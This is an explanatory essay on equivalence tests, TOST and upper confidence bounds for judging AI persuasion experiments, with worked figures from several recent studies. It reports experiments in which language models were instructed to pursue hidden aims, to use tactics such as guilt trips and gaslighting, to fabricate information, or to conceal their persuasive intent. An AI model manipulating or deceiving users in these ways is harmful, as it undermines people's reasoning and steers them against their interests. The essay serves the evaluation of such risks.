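# Equivalence tests and upper confidence bounds for AI persuasion effects

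## Why a non-significant result does not show that an AI system is harmless

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people believe. Researchers measure how much with randomised experiments that compare people who talk to a system that argues for a position with people who do not. The persuasion effect is the average difference in belief or behaviour that the system causes, relative to a stated comparison group. People care about its size partly because they fear large-scale propaganda, and partly because they fear manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning.

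When chance alone could easily have produced a difference between groups as large as the one observed, the difference is not statistically significant, and the experiment has a null result. A null result does not show that an AI system is harmless. The system may have no effect large enough to worry about, or the experiment may have been too small or too noisy to detect the effect it does have. Telling these apart requires knowing how large an effect the data still allow. Equivalence tests and related methods use this information to support a formal claim that the effect is smaller than a stated size.

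### Inside a persuasion experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 with 19 language models and 707 political issues. They count 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so the studies included 42,357 different people.

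Participants were UK adults on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each first rated three statements about one political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. They were then randomly assigned to groups. Most had a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. Some instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again.

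Random assignment makes the groups alike in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, apart from chance differences. The study needs a control group because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, even if they hear no argument in between. The persuasion effect is the treated group's average second rating minus the control group's, in percentage points. If the treated group averaged 61 and the control group 52, the effect would be 9 points. Statistically adjusting for the first rating removes a lot of noise from this comparison, because people who favoured a policy before the conversation mostly still favour it afterwards.

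Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points across the conditions they tested. A static message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a static message moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation moved it 3.6 points more. When the team followed up with participants from the first study one month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

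A null result for one configuration of an AI system is weak evidence about another, because the model's set-up made a large difference to its persuasiveness. The team estimated that post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial training on a mass of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. One method used a second model to score a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn, so that the system could send the most promising one. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for the open-source models. Two versions of GPT-4o that were similar in size but had different post-training by OpenAI differed by 3.5 points. Prompting, the written instructions a model receives before the conversation, raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. A model told to present facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as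 possible. With the most effective combination of model, prompt and training, the estimate rose to 15.9 points. Using personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points.

### Standard errors, intervals, p-values and power

Every one of these figures is an estimate. Had the random draw fallen differently, or had other people signed up that week, the figure would have come out a little higher or lower. The *standard error* is the typical size of that wobble. With two groups of equal size it is

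standard error = s × √(2/n),

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings (roughly, how far individuals lie from their group's average) and n is the number of people in each group. Because n sits under a square root, a study needs a hundred times as many people to make its standard error ten times smaller.

A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. For practical purposes, the interval is the range of effects compatible with the data.

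The *p-value* is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were exactly zero. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread a p-value of 0.72 as a 72% probability that there is no effect.

*Power* is the probability that a study will support its intended conclusion if the true effect is a given size. For an ordinary significance test, that conclusion is that there is an effect.

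Two hypothetical studies of the same chatbot use a 0–100 scale on which ratings have a standard deviation of 20, and both find that the chatbot moved people by 1 point.

| | 100 people per group | 10,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| Standard error | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 95% confidence interval | −4.5 to 6.5 | 0.45 to 1.55 |
| p-value | 0.72 | 0.0004 |
| Power to detect a true effect of 3 points | 19% | over 99% |

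The small study found no significant persuasion, but its data are compatible with an effect of 6 points, about what GPT-4o's static messages achieved in the UK. The large study found a highly significant effect, but its data are hard to reconcile with any effect above 1.6 points, so its result is the reassuring one for someone who would start to worry at 3 points. This is possible because a significance test compares the effect with zero, whereas a claim of safety compares it with a size that would matter, which is rarely zero.

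The bottom row of the table shows a worse problem, which is that the small study would miss a true effect of 3 points about four times in five. With only 20 people per group and the same spread of ratings, a study would return a null result roughly two times in three even if the system were as persuasive as the average condition in the UK studies (9.4 points). Careless measurement also makes a null result more likely, because it inflates s. So anyone who wants a null result can improve their chances of getting one by recruiting few people and measuring them badly. This gives developers a bad incentive, even if they don't run weak studies on purpose.

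### Some null results exclude a great deal

The UK studies include several null results, most of which are still informative because the samples are large. Hackenburg and colleagues do not give confidence intervals for these results in the main text, but readers can approximate them from each estimate and its p-value.

In one test the team trained open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The gain was 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.230. That p-value means the estimate is 1.2 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.22 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. Imitation may have helped a little, but it almost certainly did not add a full point. This conclusion depends on the narrow interval, because a p-value above 0.05 does not by itself rule out a large gain.

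In Study 2, the team applied the reply-scoring method to models that their developers had already post-trained, such as GPT-4.5. The estimated effect was −0.08 points (p = 0.864), but the recovered interval runs from about −1.0 to 0.8. In Study 3, the team tried the method again with a partly different set of models and 20 candidate replies per turn instead of 12, and found a gain of 0.80 points (p < 0.001). These changes may have made the method work better, but the Study 2 result had not ruled out a gain of about that size, and a reader who took it to mean "no effect" would have been wrong about Study 3.

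The team also explicitly told one model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence, this changed persuasion by −0.73 points (p = 0.157), and the recovered interval has an upper limit of about 0.3 points. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison tests only a small increase in fabrication. The low upper limit is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that permission to fabricate adds almost nothing to persuasion.

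### Do psychological tactics add anything to a hidden aim?

The first of the two published null claims examined here comes from much smaller samples. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 233 people. It defines manipulation as covert influence in pursuit of hidden objectives, often through a person's biases and emotional vulnerabilities. Each participant faced three hypothetical decisions, either financial (such as which fitness tracker to buy) or emotional (such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend). Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed the decision with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

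All the agents ran on GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent secretly aimed to steer the person towards a particular harmful option. A third agent had the same aim plus a list of eleven psychological tactics, including guilt trips, false urgency and gaslighting.

In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option 61.4% of the time with the manipulative agent, which had a hidden aim, and 28.3% of the time with the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Chance is very unlikely to explain differences of about 30 points, so these results are good evidence that an AI agent with a hidden aim can do harm in this setting.

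The null claim concerns the third agent. With the tactics added, harmful switches occurred in 59.6% of financial decisions and 41.5% of emotional ones, slightly less often than without them. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the tactics did not amplify harm, and that manipulation could become widespread because it takes no psychological expertise. They report a p-value of 1.00 for both comparisons because they used the Bonferroni correction, which guards against false alarms by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons in its family and capping the result at 1. The value therefore doesn't prove that the rates are equal. Before correction, the p-value for the financial comparison is about 0.79.

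The data are compatible with a difference of more than 10 percentage points in either direction between the two manipulative agents. The paper doesn't report a confidence interval for this difference, but we can calculate one from the group sizes. In the financial part, 38 people used each agent, which gives 114 decisions per agent. The difference is −1.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −14 to +11. In the emotional part, with 37 and 41 people, the difference is −0.9 points, with an interval of about −14 to +12.

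Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats every decision as independent. One person's three decisions tend to be similar, since a trusting participant is likely to be trusting each time. If the correlation between them were 0.3 (a made-up but ordinary value), the intervals would widen to about −18 to +14 and −17 to +15.

The tactics might have lowered the rate of harmful choices considerably or raised it by 11 points or more. An increase of 11 points would be a third of the hidden aim's effect in the financial decisions, which is large enough to matter, but the experiment had little chance of detecting it. With 114 independent decisions per agent and no correction for multiple comparisons, a standard test reaches 80% power only when the true difference is about 17 points. The authors planned their sample size in advance, but they counted decisions instead of people,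 and their target of 246 decisions per domain had to cover all three agents.

According to the paper's supplement, people who had met the agent with tactics rated the *good* option at 5.15 out of 10 on average after the financial conversations, against 5.81 for those who had met the agent with only the hidden aim. The difference of 0.66 points has an uncorrected interval of roughly 0.04 to 1.3 and an uncorrected p-value of about 0.04. The Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to 0.23, so the difference is reported as non-significant. The correction guards against announcing an effect that does not exist, but it also makes non-significant results more likely, which favours anyone claiming that an effect is absent. It would still be rash to declare that the tactics work, because the repeated decisions weaken this result too, and the ratings of the harmful target in the emotional decisions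 pointed the other way. Sabour and colleagues write in their discussion that the tactics did enhance the agent's impact in the financial scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with their headline. The data are too limited to settle the matter in either direction.

### Are tailored or interactive messages more persuasive?

The second null claim comes from a better-designed study. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school education with 1,819. Each experiment had six conditions, with about 310 people in each. In four of them, GPT-4 argued against the participant's own view through a generic message, a message tailored to the participant's background and opinions, a six-turn conversation with direct arguments, or a six-turn "motivational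 interview" in which the model drew out the participant's own reasons for changing their mind. In the two control conditions, participants read or chatted about board games.

The treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the controls, except for the motivational interview on immigration, which had no significant effect. The authors had predicted that the generic message would do worst and the interview best. They did not find this order, and they found no evidence that tailoring or interaction has "much more persuasive effect than a single generic message".

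Argyle and colleagues state that their design had sufficient power to detect differences between treatments larger than about 1.5 points (2 points in their introduction), and they grant that it might miss smaller ones. Power describes which differences a design is likely to detect, but readers need the interval around each comparison to tell which differences the results exclude. The article plots intervals for each treatment against the controls but gives none in its text for tailored or interactive messages against the generic one, though they can be roughly reconstructed. If "sufficient power" means the customary 80%, a detectable difference of 1.5 to 2 points implies a standard error of about 0.5 to 0.7, and the 95% interval would extend 1 to 1.4 points on either side of the estimate. Even if the estimated difference between tailored and generic messages were zero, the data would still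 be compatible with an advantage for tailoring of 1 point or a little more.

An extra 1 to 1.4 points is small on a 0–100 scale. But a generic message moves people by 2.5 to 4 points, so the extra effect is an improvement of somewhere between a quarter and a half, which a political campaign would value.

The UK studies tested both parts of the claim, with different results for each. On tailoring, Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. This effect is statistically significant but tiny, and the American experiments, with their smaller sample, could not have detected it. Their finding of "no evidence of an effect" is therefore consistent with the UK result. The UK result is much more useful, because its interval puts an upper bound of 0.64 points on the effect.

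The British and American studies disagree about whether conversation persuades more than a static message. In the British study, conversation had an advantage of 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues note the sharp contrast with smaller studies, citing the American one, but sample size is a poor explanation here. Argyle and colleagues report that their American study had the power to detect a difference of 2 points, so it should have detected an advantage of 3. More likely, the results differed because the conversations did. The American ones stopped at six turns, and the treatments lasted a few minutes at most, while the British ones averaged nine minutes. The studies also differed in their models, instructions, country and range of topics (two issues against several hundred). Argyle and colleagues chose short conversations deliberately and warn that longer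 ones might give other results. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation among participants, but not for the effects of a longer conversation, another topic or a newer model, which probably mattered more here.

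## Equivalence tests and one-sided upper bounds

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that an AI system has no effect, so a weak study leaves the system looking harmless by default. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as a margin, Δ, normally the smallest effect that would matter for the decision at hand. To rule out an effect of that size, researchers need data that are hard to reconcile with it, and a small or noisy study will rarely provide them. A developer who wants a reassuring result therefore has a reason to recruit many people and measure them well.

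### From generic drugs to psychology

The method comes from the regulation of generic drugs. A company that wants to sell a cheaper copy of a drug must show that the copy delivers about as much of the active substance into the blood as the original. The standard approach used to be to test for a difference and find none. To guard against weak studies, companies also estimated the test's power and required at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987), who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves generics, showed that this "power approach" gives perverse results.

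In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units, and two small studies both find a difference of 10 units between the drugs, one with a standard error of 6 and the other with a standard error of 2. Under the power approach, the imprecise study shows equivalence because the difference is not significant and the estimated power is just above 80%. The precise study does not, because the same difference is significant there. Yet the precise study is far better evidence that the true difference is below 20. Under the two one-sided tests that Schuirmann recommended, only the precise study shows equivalence.

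The power approach also has an unpredictable rate of wrongly declaring equivalence. Schuirmann calculated that for drugs differing by exactly the margin, this rate could reach 6% in a trial with about 12 people and 9.6% in one with about 42, and that the maximum approaches 20% as trials grow. Many users of the approach believed the rate was at most 5%. Argyle and colleagues' case against tailored messages is similar in form to the power approach because it combines a statement about power with the absence of a significant difference.

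The FDA now accepts a generic if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' averages lies between 80% and 125%. Psychologists took up equivalence tests much later. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one social psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. He supplied a spreadsheet and software to make equivalence tests easy to run. According to his textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, interest grew during the replication crisis, when researchers repeated well-known experiments, often found no significant effect, and needed a way to say which effect sizes their results ruled out.

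### The two tests

The procedure's name, two one-sided tests, is usually shortened to TOST. It sets two hypotheses against each other:

- H₀: the true effect is −Δ or lower, or it is +Δ or higher.
- H₁: the true effect lies between −Δ and +Δ.

H₀ is the hypothesis that the researchers try to reject. Because it has two halves, there are two test statistics:

t(lower) = (estimate + Δ) / standard error

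t(upper) = (Δ − estimate) / standard error

The lower statistic is the number of standard errors by which the estimate lies above −Δ, and the upper statistic is the number by which it lies below +Δ. In a large study, each test passes at the 5% level if its statistic is greater than 1.645, because an estimate misses the true value by more than 1.645 standard errors in a given direction only 5% of the time. Small studies need a slightly higher threshold. Researchers can claim equivalence only if both tests pass, so they usually report just the larger of the two p-values.

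A little rearranging connects the tests to a confidence interval. The lower test passes when

estimate − 1.645 × standard error > −Δ,

and the upper test passes when

estimate + 1.645 × standard error < Δ.

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval. TOST at the 5% level therefore passes exactly when the whole 90% interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

A 5% equivalence test uses a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because the true effect cannot be both too high and too low. Suppose it is exactly +Δ. The researchers will wrongly declare it negligible only if chance pushes the estimate far enough down, which happens at most 5% of the time. If chance pushes the estimate far up instead, they will correctly not declare the effect negligible. For the same reason, they don't need to correct for running two tests. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union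 tests and equivalence confidence sets*, place TOST in a wider family of procedures that support a claim only if every component test passes. They also warn that a 5% equivalence test does not always correspond to a 90% interval. It does for the simple difference between two averages, which is what most persuasion experiments estimate.

### Does an AI label make a chatbot less persuasive?

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment that used TOST as planned in advance. It tested whether telling people that a chatbot is an AI reduces the chatbot's influence. The experiment took place a week before 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to require that people who talk to a chatbot know that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited 1,500 UK adults through Prolific and assigned each of them one of 60 policy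 issues, chosen from the UK studies by Hackenburg and colleagues because persuasion there had been relatively strong. Participants rated the policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, and rated the policy again. The chatbot argued for the policy with facts and evidence and was instructed to hide its aim.

The researchers randomised only what people saw on the survey page. A control group of 509 saw an ordinary chat window. A label group of 494 saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat and a banner throughout. A third group of 497 saw the same label, a statement that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and the instructions themselves.

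After adjustment for people's first ratings and for the issue, the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points on a 0–100 scale, with a standard error of 1.23. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had registered a margin of ±3.7 points before collecting data, based on a standardised effect of 0.15 and the spread of ratings in a pilot. Anyone can redo the test by hand:

t(lower) = (0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 = 3.06

t(upper) = (3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 = 2.96

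Both test statistics are well above 1.645. The upper statistic is the smaller, and its p-value of about 0.0015 matches the published 0.0016 apart from rounding. The 90% interval is 0.06 ± 1.645 × 1.23, or about −1.96 to 2.08. The published interval, −1.97 to 2.08, differs only by rounding and lies well inside ±3.7.

TOST passes for any margin larger than the end of the 90% interval that lies further from zero, so any margin above 2.08 would have passed here. With a margin of 2 points, the upper statistic would have been 1.58 and the test would have failed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report the smallest supported margin as ±2.1 and present it as a description of the data, not a second test. When they excluded conversations with technical errors and participants who had apparently used AI to write their own answers, this margin rose to 2.37.

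### What was equivalent

The chatbot in this experiment was persuasive. Support for the assigned policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group and by 13.1 points in the label group. The equivalence test compares persuasion with and without the label, so the result is evidence that the label made little difference, not that the chatbot had little effect. A headline such as "AI persuasion equivalent to control" would be statistically accurate but would badly mislead most readers.

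The 12.6 points are also a change from before to after, not strictly a persuasion effect. The experiment had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation, so some of the change could be ordinary drift in people's answers. The 0.06-point difference comes from a randomised comparison. It is smaller than the raw gap of 0.5 points because the label group happened to start 1.7 points lower, and people who start lower tend to rise more.

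The equivalence margin of 3.7 points is 29% of the 12.6-point shift, so a label that removed a quarter of the chatbot's influence would still have counted as equivalent. The data support a stronger claim, because the lower end of the interval corresponds to a reduction of about 16%. In the control group, 98% of people said they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them little new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that labels might work differently in a social media feed, where people often cannot tell who or what wrote a post.

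The test also covers only the average across all 60 issues. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr split the issues by persuadability, they estimated label effects of +1.10 points (p = 0.504) for the less persuadable half and −0.80 points (p = 0.664) for the more persuadable half, and described both as small. Those p-values imply 90% intervals of about −1.6 to 3.8 and −3.8 to 2.2. Each extends just beyond the ±3.7 margin, so neither half would have passed the equivalence test. Halving the number of participants makes each interval about 1.4 times as wide, so even a small estimate can fail the test.

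Two further equivalence tests concerned people's impressions of the chatbot. The label changed warmth towards it by 1.35 points out of 100 (90% interval −0.96 to 3.65, margin ±5.2). It changed agreement that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale (−0.13 to 0.22, margin ±0.4). The second test measured perceived manipulation. People can miss manipulation that bypasses their reasoning, so the result cannot show whether any occurred.

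Disclosing the chatbot's intent reduced persuasion by 6.77 points compared with the control group (95% interval 4.36 to 9.19) and by 6.83 points compared with the label alone. The raw shift in attitudes fell to 6.3 points. The disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal the aim all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. But it does show that a notice could change people's ratings in this set-up, which makes the label's tiny effect more believable.

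### When only the upper side matters

Most safety claims about persuasion have a direction. The worry is that a chatbot moves people too far towards the position it argues for, and a regulator with this worry has no reason to make a developer rule out a large effect the other way. The hypotheses then become simpler:

- H₀: the true effect is Δ or higher.
- H₁: the true effect is below Δ.

Only the upper of the two tests remains. It passes at the 5% level when (Δ − estimate) / standard error is greater than 1.645, which is the same as

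estimate + 1.645 × standard error < Δ.

The left-hand side is the 95% upper confidence bound. Over repeated studies, a bound calculated this way lies above the true effect 95% of the time. The two hypothetical studies in the previous section both estimated an effect of 1 point. The bound is 5.7 points for the study with 100 people per group and 1.5 points for the one with 10,000, so only the larger study passes with a margin of 3 points.

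The upper end of an ordinary 95% interval is a 97.5% upper bound. It is slightly stricter than a one-sided 95% bound because it uses 1.96 standard errors instead of 1.645. Either is legitimate, but researchers should choose one before they see the data and state which one they used.

Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. They typically use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an established one by more than a margin, for instance when the new treatment is cheaper or easier to take. Wellek and Blettner, in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*, recommend confidence intervals as the simplest way to show either non-inferiority or equivalence. Higher scores often mean better health in a drug trial, so the margin is below zero, but when persuasion is the harm, higher scores are worse and the margin is above zero. Terminology varies, and Lakens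 calls a test against the upper bound alone a "test for inferiority".

Testing one side also requires fewer participants. In an example from Lakens's textbook, a 90% chance of passing requires 88 people per group for the two-sided test and 70 for the one-sided test. However, the one-sided test ignores effects in the other direction, so a chatbot that moved people 20 points away from its position would easily pass.

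This matters in at least three situations. Backfiring can itself be the harm, as when a health chatbot recommends vaccination and puts people off it. A hostile user can exploit a chatbot that reliably backfires by instructing it to argue for the opposite of what he wants people to believe. And sometimes the claim is that a change makes no practical difference, as in the label experiment. The lower limit, −1.97, is relevant to people who hope that labels protect the public by reducing persuasion, and the upper limit, 2.08, to anyone who fears that an official badge makes a chatbot more credible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's claim covers both possibilities, so it needs both tests.

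### Significant and equivalent are separate questions

A significance test and an equivalence test on the same data can give four combinations of results. The table shows all four, using comparisons from the UK studies by Hackenburg and colleagues and from the label experiment. The margin of ±1 point is only illustrative, and none of the researchers chose it. The intervals for the UK studies are approximations from the published p-values and confidence intervals.

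| Comparison | Estimate (points) | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within ±1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 | −0.10 to 0.62 | No | Yes |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 0.25 to 0.61 | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosing the chatbot's intent | −6.77 | −8.79 to −4.75 | Yes | No |
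| Telling the model to fabricate information | −0.73 | −1.58 to 0.12 | No | No |
| Labelling the chatbot as AI | 0.06 | −1.97 to 2.08 | No | No |

The effect of personal information is almost certainly real and almost certainly smaller than 1 point. Large studies often produce this combination, since with enough participants almost any effect, however small, becomes statistically significant. A developer with such a result can write that its system has a measurable effect below the margin, but should not write that it has no effect.

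When an effect is not significant, passing an equivalence test still does not show that it is zero. Lakens's textbook chapter advises against phrases such as "no effect" or "comparable". It recommends naming the range and stating that the researchers rejected effects outside it at a given error rate. In Study 2 of the UK studies, the 90% interval for the reply-scoring method ran from about −0.9 to 0.7. An equivalence test with bounds of ±1 point would have passed, but the result would still have been compatible with the 0.80-point gain in Study 3.

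The last two rows of the table are inconclusive. The fabrication result fails only on the lower side. Its upper bound is 0.12, so it would pass a one-sided test for ruling out a full-point gain in persuasion from permission to fabricate. The label result fails on both sides, although its estimate is the closest to zero of the five. It passed with a margin of 3.7 but fails with a margin of 1. An equivalence result therefore has no meaning unless its margin is stated.

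### Negligible, too large or inconclusive

An effect that is significantly above zero but fails the equivalence test may still be small enough to accept, though it is easy to misread as too large. Suppose a study with a margin of 3 points estimates an effect of 2.5 points with a standard error of 1. The effect is significantly above zero, and the system fails the test because the upper bound of 4.1 is above the margin. But the data are also compatible with a true effect of 2 points, which would be acceptable. The study shows that there is some effect but doesn't establish whether it is above or below the margin.

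Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, explain a procedure that separates these cases. Goeman, Solari and Stijnen developed it for medical statistics in 2010. It adds to TOST a test of whether the effect lies above +Δ and another of whether it lies below −Δ. At the 5% level, the rules are:

- The effect is *negligible* if the 90% interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.
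- The effect is *too large*, in one direction or the other, if the 95% interval lies entirely beyond +Δ or entirely beyond −Δ.
- In every other case the result is *inconclusive*.

One interval is wider because, if the true effect is negligible, chance can produce a false positive on either side of the negligible range, so each side gets only half of the 5% error rate. A claim that the effect is negligible needs no such correction because both of its tests must pass. Researchers who would have passed TOST therefore still pass when the extra tests are added.

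When the procedure is applied to the label experiment with its original margin of ±3.7, the label's effect counts as negligible because its 90% interval lies inside the margin. The disclosure of intent reduced persuasion by more than the margin, since its 95% interval, −9.19 to −4.36, lies entirely below −3.7. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned an equivalence test only for the label, so the disclosure was classified after the fact. That classification is still more informative than their significance test, which shows only that the disclosure had some effect.

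When only the upper side matters, the system passes if the 95% upper bound is below Δ and fails if the 95% *lower* bound is above Δ. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Both bounds can be set 1.645 standard errors from the estimate, because a false pass is possible only if the true effect is above Δ and a false failure only if it is below.

For AI safety, the third category is useful because it stops people from treating weak evidence as proof that a system is safe or unsafe. Researchers can collect more data after an inconclusive result, but each additional look at the data is another chance for a false result. If they intend to look repeatedly, they need to plan for it and use stricter thresholds. Isager and Fitzgerald's example of a company that keeps running an experiment on a sales tactic until it reaches a significant conclusion is therefore bad advice if taken literally. More data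 may also leave the result inconclusive, because if the true effect is very close to the margin, the interval will keep including Δ until the study is enormous.

### Doesn't a confidence interval already tell us this?

One could object that the equivalence test, the one-sided test and the three-sided test are redundant, because all three can be computed from an estimate and its standard error. A researcher could publish the confidence interval and let readers compare it with whatever margin they like.

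The objection is right about the arithmetic, and researchers should always publish the interval, because readers may reasonably reject the chosen margin. But publishing an interval doesn't commit researchers to saying which effects are too large. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's interval allows the label to reduce persuasion by up to 1.97 points. Some readers will call that negligible, and others will say that a 16% reduction in the influence of a mass campaign is worth having. Researchers who pick the margin after seeing the result can always settle this in their own favour, because every study passes at a margin just beyond the end of its own interval. Even the hypothetical study with 100 people per group would "establish equivalence" within ±6 points. Passing a test that no result could fail provides no evidence that the system is safe. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's pass is informative because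 they registered ±3.7 in advance, so their test could have failed.

A bound calculated after seeing the data is still valid. We can say with 95% confidence that the label's effect lies within ±2.08 points, because the procedure produces bounds that contain the true effect at least 95% of the time. The bound estimates how large the effect could be, but whether an effect of that size is acceptable is a separate judgement, and a margin chosen from the same data cannot justify that judgement. Schuirmann made a related point about drugs when he insisted that experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, not the statistician, should set the limits.

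Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, objects that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision and not purely an inference, so the method should account for the losses from each kind of mistake. He shows that in a simple trial this can give a seriously different answer from the usual tests. The same argument applies to chatbots. Clearing a system that manipulates millions of people is a worse mistake than delaying a harmless one by a few months, and the conventional 5% error rate doesn't reflect the difference. If regulators agree, they can demand a lower error rate or a smaller margin. A full decision analysis would be more coherent, but somebody has to put numbers on the losses, and a developer who does so for its own product has an obvious incentive to understate the harm from a mistaken clearance. A margin and an error rate fixed in advance are cruder, but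 outsiders can check whether the developer kept to them.

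## Which effect is being bounded

"The effect is below 3 points" is an incomplete claim, even if the statistics behind it are sound. Readers also need to know which outcome the researchers measured, when they measured it, which comparison group they used and who took part. Changing any of these can make the same AI system look far more or less persuasive.

The comparison group is the easiest to overlook. Suppose people who receive no information rate a policy at 50 out of 100 on average, people who read a one-sided leaflet rate it at 56, and people who talk to a chatbot rate it at 58. The chatbot's effect is 8 points relative to no information and 2 points relative to the leaflet. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.5 points, the 95% upper bounds are 8.8 and 2.8 points, so a developer with a margin of 3 points fails with the first comparison and passes with the second. Both bounds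 are correct, but the first limits how far the chatbot moves opinion, while the second limits how much further it moves opinion than existing leaflets do.

The studies in the earlier sections used four kinds of comparison group, and each one gives the effect a different meaning.

| Study | Comparison group | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No persuasive conversation | The system's whole effect on opinion |
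| Argyle and colleagues | Reading or chatting about board games | The whole effect, apart from that of reading or chatting as such |
| Sabour and colleagues | A neutral agent that tries to help | The effect of a hidden aim |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same chatbot without a label | The effect of the label |

The result can also depend on when opinion is measured. In the UK studies, conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, and 36% to 42% of that effect, or between 3 and 4 points, remained a month later. With a margin of 5 points, GPT-4o would fail on the day of the conversation and might pass a month later. The later measurement is more relevant to a slow drift in public opinion, but the immediate one is more relevant when people act soon after the conversation, for example by moving their savings within an hour. A bound on the effect of one conversation also does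 not cover the effect of talking to the same chatbot every evening.

The outcome is the hardest of the four to choose, because most people worry about manipulation while most experiments measure persuasion.

### Definitions of manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The team considers manipulation harmful in itself, whether or not it works, and calls this "process harm". "Outcome harm" occurs only if the manipulation succeeds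 and the change is against the person's interests.

Other definitions of manipulation differ. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the same research, describes it as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices, so influence toward a harmless choice would not count. Sabour and colleagues look for covert influence in pursuit of hidden objectives. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

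These definitions can disagree even about ordinary cases, such as a chatbot that exaggerates the dangers of smoking until a frightened user quits. Akbulut and colleagues would count this as manipulation, since their list of manipulative techniques includes exaggerating real dangers. King's definition would exclude it, because quitting is a good choice. Sabour and colleagues would count it only if the chatbot hid its aim. The EU prohibition would probably not apply, because nobody suffered significant harm. Developers who claim to have found little manipulation therefore have to say which definition they used.

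Researchers also measure manipulation in two ways. *Efficacy* is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with the AI system. *Propensity* is how often the system uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. Measuring efficacy requires human participants and a comparison group, while measuring propensity takes far fewer resources because it requires only transcripts and a reliable way to classify them. The bounds discussed so far all concern efficacy.

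### What a bound on persuasion implies about manipulation

Two chatbots could each raise people's willingness to get a flu vaccine by 8 points, one by explaining clinical trial results and the other by inventing a story about a dead child. Participants' ratings could be identical in the two experiments because they measure how much attitudes changed, not why, so attitude change alone cannot distinguish good arguments from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

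A bound on all persuasion can still be informative about manipulation. As a simplification, divide the average effect into two parts:

total effect = R + M,

where R is the shift due to rational persuasion and M is the shift due to manipulation. If a study shows that the total is below 3 points, and R is zero or positive, then M must also be below 3 points. The bound on manipulation is loose, since R may account for most of the total, but it is valid.

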